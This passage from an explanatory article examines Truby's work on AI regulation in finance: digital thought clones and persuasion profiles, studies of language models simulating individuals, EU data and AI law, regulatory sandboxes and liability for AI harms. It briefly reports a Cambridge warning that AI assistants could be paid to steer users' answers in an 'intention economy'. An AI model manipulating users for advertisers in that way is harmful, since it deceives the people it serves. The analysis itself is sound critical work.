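In Singapore, where Truby now works, the Monetary Authority proposed AI risk guidelines for all financial institutions in November 2025. Firms would list their AI systems, rate each one by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it, and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. Ignoring such guidelines is not an offence, but the authority can take it into account when it assesses a firm. Because banks depend on the authority for their licences, this puts considerably more pressure on them than a voluntary code would. The proposal covers the customer-facing and compliance uses in Truby's scheme, but not the authority's own AI.

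### Digital thought clones

The data lenders collect can also help them sell. Truby and colleagues report that Lloyds Banking Group was investing in a system to identify what its customers need, sometimes before the need arises. Later the same year, Truby and one of those colleagues, Rafael Brown, argued in *Human digital thought clones* (2020) that companies are working towards a model of each consumer that can predict what that person will choose.

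They distinguish several kinds of digital clone. An audio-visual clone imitates someone's face or voice, as a deepfake does. A memory or personality clone is meant to preserve a person's mind, for example so that relatives can talk to a version of someone who has died. A consumer behaviour clone is a profile of a group of similar customers. A digital thought clone gathers everything known about one living person and keeps recording that person's choices and ways of deciding. A behaviour clone might predict that parents in their thirties will buy pushchairs, whereas a thought clone would predict that one particular father will buy a certain pushchair on Friday, after he is paid, if the shop takes 10% off.

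Mocanu and Sibony (2023), in *EU consumer law meets digital twins*, explain how companies build something close to this. Websites record logins, clicks and purchases, often without the visitor noticing. Some systems add data about the body, such as typing rhythm, voice or heart rate. Machine learning finds patterns in these records, which are used to predict what the person will do next. One result is a "persuasion profile", an estimate of which sales techniques work best on that individual. One shopper may respond to a low stock warning and another to a recommendation from friends. The company tries the technique and uses the result to improve the estimate.

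The profiles are often wrong. Mocanu and Sibony point out that people who move to another country may keep seeing advertisements for shops near their old home. Several companies may also hold different models of the same person, each with its own gaps.

The motive for building thought clones is profit. Truby and Brown call an accurate clone the "Holy Grail" for advertisers and data companies, which already trade in predictions of behaviour. Researchers at the University of Cambridge warn that AI assistants could one day extend this trade into an "intention economy", detecting what users are about to want and selling that information before the users have made up their minds. When someone asks an assistant about the weather in Lisbon, for example, an airline might already have paid to influence the answer.

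### How well software can imitate one person

Language models have made it possible to test part of the forecast. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same survey twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. The simulations matched the participants' answers about 69% of the time. The study's headline result of 85% is the second figure divided by the first. Without the interviews, simulations given only facts such as age, sex and race scored 71% on the same scale.

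However, this kind of accuracy can make a model look better than it is. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a program that always predicts yes will be right 70% of the time without using any information about individuals. A stricter test is whether the model can predict how people's answers differ.

Peng, Gui and colleagues ran that test in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025). They built simulations from volunteers' answers to about 500 earlier questions, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The detailed personal data helped the model rank people but did little to improve predictions of any one person's exact answer. The simulations also gave less varied answers than the people did, and worked better for participants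 with more education and higher incomes.

On this evidence, the thought clone that Truby and Brown describe did not exist in 2025. Newer models may do better, and a company that watches someone shop every day has different data from a researcher with a questionnaire. An advertiser also doesn't need a very accurate clone. If a company shows an advertisement to a million people and 1% of them buy, a crude model that raises this to 1.5% brings in 5,000 more sales, even though it is wrong about nearly everyone. A lender using the same model would wrongly refuse many people, so poor accuracy exposes consumers to some of the dangers in the article even as it protects them from others.

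Developers are also starting to combine the types of clone. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, propose connecting a language model to a person's data so that it can converse as that person would. Such a system might help someone answer routine messages, or help a salesman find arguments that would work on them. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* recommends treating these simulations as tools for particular contexts. That seems right, because a copy that someone commissions to answer her messages raises different problems from one that a shop makes without telling her.

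### Whether a European-style law would help

Truby and Brown want more countries to urgently pass laws like the GDPR to stop companies from making and using thought clones without permission. Such laws would help in some ways, since the GDPR lets people ask what data a company holds on them and order it to stop profiling them for direct marketing. The company has to obey that order, whatever its commercial interests.

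But the GDPR had applied for more than two years when the article came out, and European consumers were being profiled too. Mocanu and Sibony note that profiling can still happen without a person's express consent or knowledge. *Digital Doppelgangers* (2025) adds that the GDPR has no provisions written specifically for AI copies of people, though its general rules on personal data still apply to them. The greater problem is that Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects, which include refusing a loan but usually not timing an advertisement for a moment of weakness.

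Consent is a poor safeguard as well. In *Banking on AI*, Truby and his co-authors observe that applicants usually give access to their online purchase history through a dense licence agreement. In *Clones in the Machine*, a critique of digital cloning in research, Brooke (2025) proposes decentralised data storage and dynamic consent, which lets people change their permissions over time. This would be an improvement for volunteers in a study, but a shopper with profiles at fifty companies would have to manage fifty sets of permissions, and most people would give up.

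Consumer law could put the burden on the seller instead, but EU courts generally judge a sales practice by its effect on an "average consumer" who is reasonably careful and well informed. Mocanu and Sibony argue that this hypothetical person is a poor standard when the seller knows the actual buyer. For example, a countdown clock might not sway the average consumer but still work every time on a man whose profile shows that he buys in a panic.

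Later EU laws come closer to addressing the problem. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing children advertisements based on profiling. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI that manipulates or deceives people into decisions they would not otherwise have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. That ban could cover a clone used to persuade someone to take out a ruinous loan. It probably would not cover clones used to get a million customers to overspend by €5 a week each, although the seller would collect €260 million a year.

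## Supervised testing of financial technology and high-risk AI

Truby has also argued for regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply. The regulator sometimes relaxes a few rules for these firms. Truby proposed an enlarged sandbox for British financial technology in 2018, and in 2021 he and three colleagues proposed one for high-risk AI.

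### How the British sandbox works

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened its sandbox to applications in June 2016. According to *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), the idea came from Sir Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, who borrowed it from clinical trials of medicines.

Suppose a start-up has built an app that recommends pensions. Giving such advice without authorisation is a crime in Britain, and full authorisation takes money and staff that a company with an untested product may not have. In the sandbox, the start-up could get restricted authorisation to advise, say, 300 customers for six months, with safeguards agreed in advance. If the test went well, it could apply for full authorisation.

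The FCA considered letting sandbox firms operate without authorisation but decided against it, partly because the law limited its power to do so and partly because customers are more likely to trust a regulated product. *Thinking Inside the Box* (2018), by the law firm Debevoise, explains how the FCA can ease firms' fear of later enforcement action. But the FCA also protects customers. For example, a firm that tests digital currencies for sending money abroad must fully guarantee the sums it sends.

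The FCA accepted 50 of the first 146 applicants, and 41 of those 50 had tested or were testing their products when it reviewed the first year (CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*). The scheme is still running, and in November 2025 the FCA invited issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, to join a special group (Latham & Watkins' *FCA Regulatory Sandboxes*).

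### Sandbox 2.0

In his 2018 article, Truby argued that the sandbox had been so successful that London was losing its advantage. He listed thirteen other jurisdictions, including Hong Kong, Singapore and Abu Dhabi, that had started sandboxes between September 2016 and August 2017. London was home to 17 of the world's top 50 financial technology firms, but Britain was about to leave the EU, and start-ups could now get similar treatment elsewhere. He therefore proposed a more generous scheme called "Sandbox 2.0".

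Much of the article is about which laws would have to change. Truby identifies three government orders: one lists the financial activities that need authorisation, another defines when someone carries them on as a business, and the third sets out who is exempt. The Treasury can amend all three without a new Act of Parliament, which made the plan more practical.

The boldest reform would let sandbox firms raise money from amateur investors around the world. In a survey that Truby cites, 34% of British financial technology firms said that raising equity was a key problem. A start-up that needs £500,000 and can't interest a venture capital fund might raise £50 from each of 10,000 people. The company Block.one raised far more in 2018, when it completed a $4 billion initial coin offering, which is a sale of digital tokens to the public.

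In 2019 Block.one paid a $24 million penalty to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that it should have registered the sale. British approval doesn't make an offer legal in other countries, so a worldwide model would need either the consent of other regulators or a lawyer in every country where the firm had investors.

The investors would also have little protection. Truby cites the FCA's warning that people who buy into coin offerings should be prepared to lose everything. Sandbox safeguards protect a product's users, such as the pension app's 300 customers, but not the 10,000 investors who paid for its development. Those investors might also take the FCA's acceptance of the firm as a sign that it was a good investment, which the FCA does not assess.

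Competition between sandboxes may also lead countries to try to be more lenient than one another to attract firms. Ahern warns of this within the EU, where developers could shop around among national AI sandboxes.

### Whether the sandbox helped firms raise money

The FCA reported that 90% of the firms that completed the first round of tests were moving towards a wider launch. At least 40% had received investment during or after their tests, according to Out-Law's *Participation in the regulatory sandbox helps fintechs attract investment, says FCA*. These figures are weak evidence on their own that the tests helped, because the FCA had turned away about two-thirds of applicants and the firms it chose might have found investors anyway.

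Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, dealt with this problem better by comparing firms that entered the sandbox with firms that did not, before and after entry. Entering the sandbox led firms to raise 15% more capital and increased their probability of raising any by 50%. If 10 in 100 comparable firms would have raised capital in a given period, about 15 in 100 sandbox firms did. The results were similar when the researchers compared earlier entrants with later ones, which is a fairer comparison because the FCA had selected both groups.

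Cornelli and colleagues suggest two reasons: investors knew more about the firms, and the firms faced lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty. Firms gave the FCA much the same reasons, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*.

This is fairly strong evidence that a place in the sandbox helped a firm raise money. It is weaker evidence that the country gained, because investors may have backed sandbox firms instead of their rivals. It also doesn't show whether customers benefited or were harmed. Ahern notes that research on the effects of sandboxes is scarce and that policymakers report mixed results on competition.

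Critics also object that a sandbox takes a great deal of staff time and directly helps only the firms inside it. An innovation hub, an office that answers firms' questions about the rules without running tests, can help many more. The FCA turned away 96 firms in the first year, and a prompt answer might have helped them more than a better sandbox.

### The 2021 proposal for high-risk AI

Truby, Rafael Brown, Imad Antoine Ibrahim and Oriol Caudevilla Parellada applied the idea to AI in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2021). They were responding to the European Commission's draft AI Act, which sorted AI uses into four levels of risk:

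- Unacceptable: uses that the law bans, such as some forms of social scoring by governments.
- High: uses that the law permits under strict requirements, such as software that assesses students.
- Limited: uses that mainly require openness, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal: everything else, with no new duties.

The article is mostly about who should pay when a high-risk system harms someone. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour, although its developer tested it thoroughly. Under fault-based liability, the developer must compensate the patient only if it failed to take proper care. Under strict liability, the developer must pay either way. Strict liability is attractive for AI because a patient can hardly prove that the developer was careless when the software's workings are opaque.

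Truby and his co-authors worry about how strict liability would affect developers, especially small ones. They think it would amount to a ban on developing black boxes that are hard to test, according to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI* (2023). They would keep strict liability but add a sandbox in which firms could explore ideas, try out applications or work on compliance. The question of liability would come up only after successful testing.

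The word "ban" is too strong, because European manufacturers have faced strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive, and small manufacturers still exist, in part because they can buy insurance. A stronger argument would be that insurers may refuse to cover a new kind of AI, or charge a very high price, because they have no record of past accidents.

The reliance on successful testing is also a problem. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, a test of 1,000 decisions has about a 90% chance of missing it. The systems that the authors think most need a sandbox are also the hardest to test, so a pass would be weak evidence that a system is safe.

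The Commission's draft already included AI sandboxes, but it had three gaps from a developer's point of view. It did not require any country to set one up, and it left the conditions for joining and taking part to later rules. It also kept participants liable for any harm to third parties, and liability was the threat that most concerned Truby and his co-authors.

### Who pays when a test goes wrong

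A legislature could offer relief during the test by applying fault-based liability, capping damages, or suspending liability altogether.

A firm with €2 million in assets wants to test a system that has a 1% chance of causing €10 million of harm. The expected cost of the harm is €100,000, so the test is worth the risk if it would bring the firm and society €300,000 in benefits. But an accident would bankrupt the firm. Truby and his co-authors argue that this prospect may deter the founder from running the test, and they are right about a founder who has put everything into the firm.

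Strict liability would not fully protect the victims either. The firm can pay only what it has, so after an accident the victims would get at most €2 million and lose the other €8 million. The firm's own expected cost is therefore only €20,000, although the expected harm is €100,000. A bolder founder might go ahead with a test worth only €50,000. Strict liability can therefore deter cautious owners of small firms too much and reckless ones too little.

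If the law suspends liability during the test, the founder goes ahead, and the victims of any accident lose the whole €10 million. Fault-based liability has the same result if the firm was careful or nobody can prove that it wasn't. If liability is capped at €1 million, the victims lose €9 million. All three options leave the victims bearing more of the harm without reducing it.

A shared fund could pay the compensation instead. If 100 such firms each contributed €100,000, the fund would hold €10 million, enough for the one accident expected among them. It would also need a reserve or a state guarantee, because there is about a one in four chance of two or more accidents. Clinical trials already have a somewhat similar arrangement, since EU law requires member states to have a system, such as insurance or a guarantee, to compensate people injured in a trial. Sandboxes adopted supervised testing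 from medicine, but mostly without a compensation system of this kind.

A smaller test is often the simplest answer. If the harm grows with the number of users, running the test at a twentieth of its size cuts the possible harm to €500,000, which the firm can afford. The FCA's sandbox already limits risk this way, without taking away anyone's right to compensation. A smaller test would not work for a system that could cause a disaster on its first use.

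### Problems with the article's evidence

Truby and his co-authors combine two different proposals when they describe the EU as heading for one strict regime. The first was an October 2020 European Parliament resolution that asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The second was the Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021, a product safety law that imposed duties and fines but gave victims no new right to compensation. The authors concede that the draft's liability standard is unclear, which undermines the claim that small firms were about to face a strict one.

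The Parliament's version was also milder than the word "strict" suggests. It capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for certain other losses, and it required operators to carry insurance. The firm in the example would have had to buy insurance before the test, and an accident that injured people would probably not have ruined it, but the victims would still not have recovered most of their €10 million.

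The article's case study of the UK Information Commissioner's sandbox, which helps organisations use personal data lawfully, is weak for another reason. It relies on participants' satisfaction, but they had received free advice from the official who could otherwise fine them, so they were unlikely to complain. A better test would be whether their products broke the law less often, or harmed fewer people, than similar products developed outside the sandbox.

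The authors also use an estimate that compliance would add 17% to the cost of AI. The figure comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Commission had ordered. CEPS, the think tank that led the study, later complained that others were misusing the number. Its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10% of the total, and only to companies that did not already meet any of the requirements. A developer that already checks its software for accuracy would pay less.

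Another think tank applied the 17% to all AI investment and concluded that the law would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. The original study's yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to about €4.4 billion, even though they are based on a high estimate of investment and include the cost of official product checks.

Renda and colleagues do give estimates that support the worry about small firms. A company without a quality management system (documented procedures for building and checking its products) would pay between €193,000 and €330,050 to set one up and get its first product approved, then about €71,400 a year. Because many of these costs are fixed, a firm with 50 employees would pay roughly 60% more per employee in the first year than a firm with 100. Some companies said they might avoid regulated AI altogether. These estimates rely heavily on one expert's experience with medical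 devices, but they are more relevant to a start-up than the 17% figure.

These are all costs of following the rules, whereas the article is mainly about the cost of paying for accidents. Relief from liability would not save a firm any of the €193,000, but free advice from a regulator might save it some. The figures therefore support an ordinary sandbox better than the one the article proposes.

### The law since 2021

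The final AI Act includes part of what Truby and his co-authors wanted. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 Council and Parliament negotiators agreed to extend it to 2 August 2027. The Commission's proposals of November 2025 also included an EU-level sandbox, which its AI Office would set up from 2028, according to the Council of the EU. The Act requires the Commission to write common rules for the national sandboxes, which partly fills the second gap in the draft.

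Under Article 57, a firm that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaking the Act during the test. But it remains liable under EU and national law for any damage to third parties. This is sensible, because an injured person could lose far more from a waived claim for damages than the treasury would from a waived fine.

Critics say that continued liability may deter developers from joining, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). That seems unlikely to be the main obstacle, because a developer that stays out is also liable for damage and can be fined as well. Liability might stop a firm from building the system at all, but it gives the firm no reason to build it outside the sandbox. The critics' stronger objection is that small firms may lack the lawyers and staff to apply, even though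 the Act lets them join for free.

Ahern finds more convincing reasons for a firm to stay away. It may fear for its trade secrets. The regulator can't relax the Act's requirements for it, although some financial regulators relax theirs for firms in their sandboxes. Completing the tests also doesn't give a firm a legal presumption that its product complies, whereas following the EU's official technical standards does. The firm gets a report on what it did, which the authorities must take into account when they assess the product, but a busy start-up may reasonably prefer to follow the standards.

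The EU's liability law has developed separately from its sandboxes. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have kept fault-based liability but made fault easier to prove, for example by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national law, which varies by country.

The EU is separately extending strict liability to AI through its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by defective software will not have to prove that the developer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving the defect is excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data,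 but not a wrongly refused loan, so it would not have helped the Finnish credit applicant.

The directive contains no exemption for sandboxes, but two of its general defences could help a firm testing a product. A developer is not liable if it had not yet put the product on the market or into service, which should cover a closed laboratory test but perhaps not a trial with real customers. In most cases, a developer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this defence.

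If neither defence applied, the firm with €2 million would owe its victims the full €10 million, since the directive sets no cap. The directive does not require insurance either, so an uninsured firm would go bankrupt and leave the victims about €8 million short.
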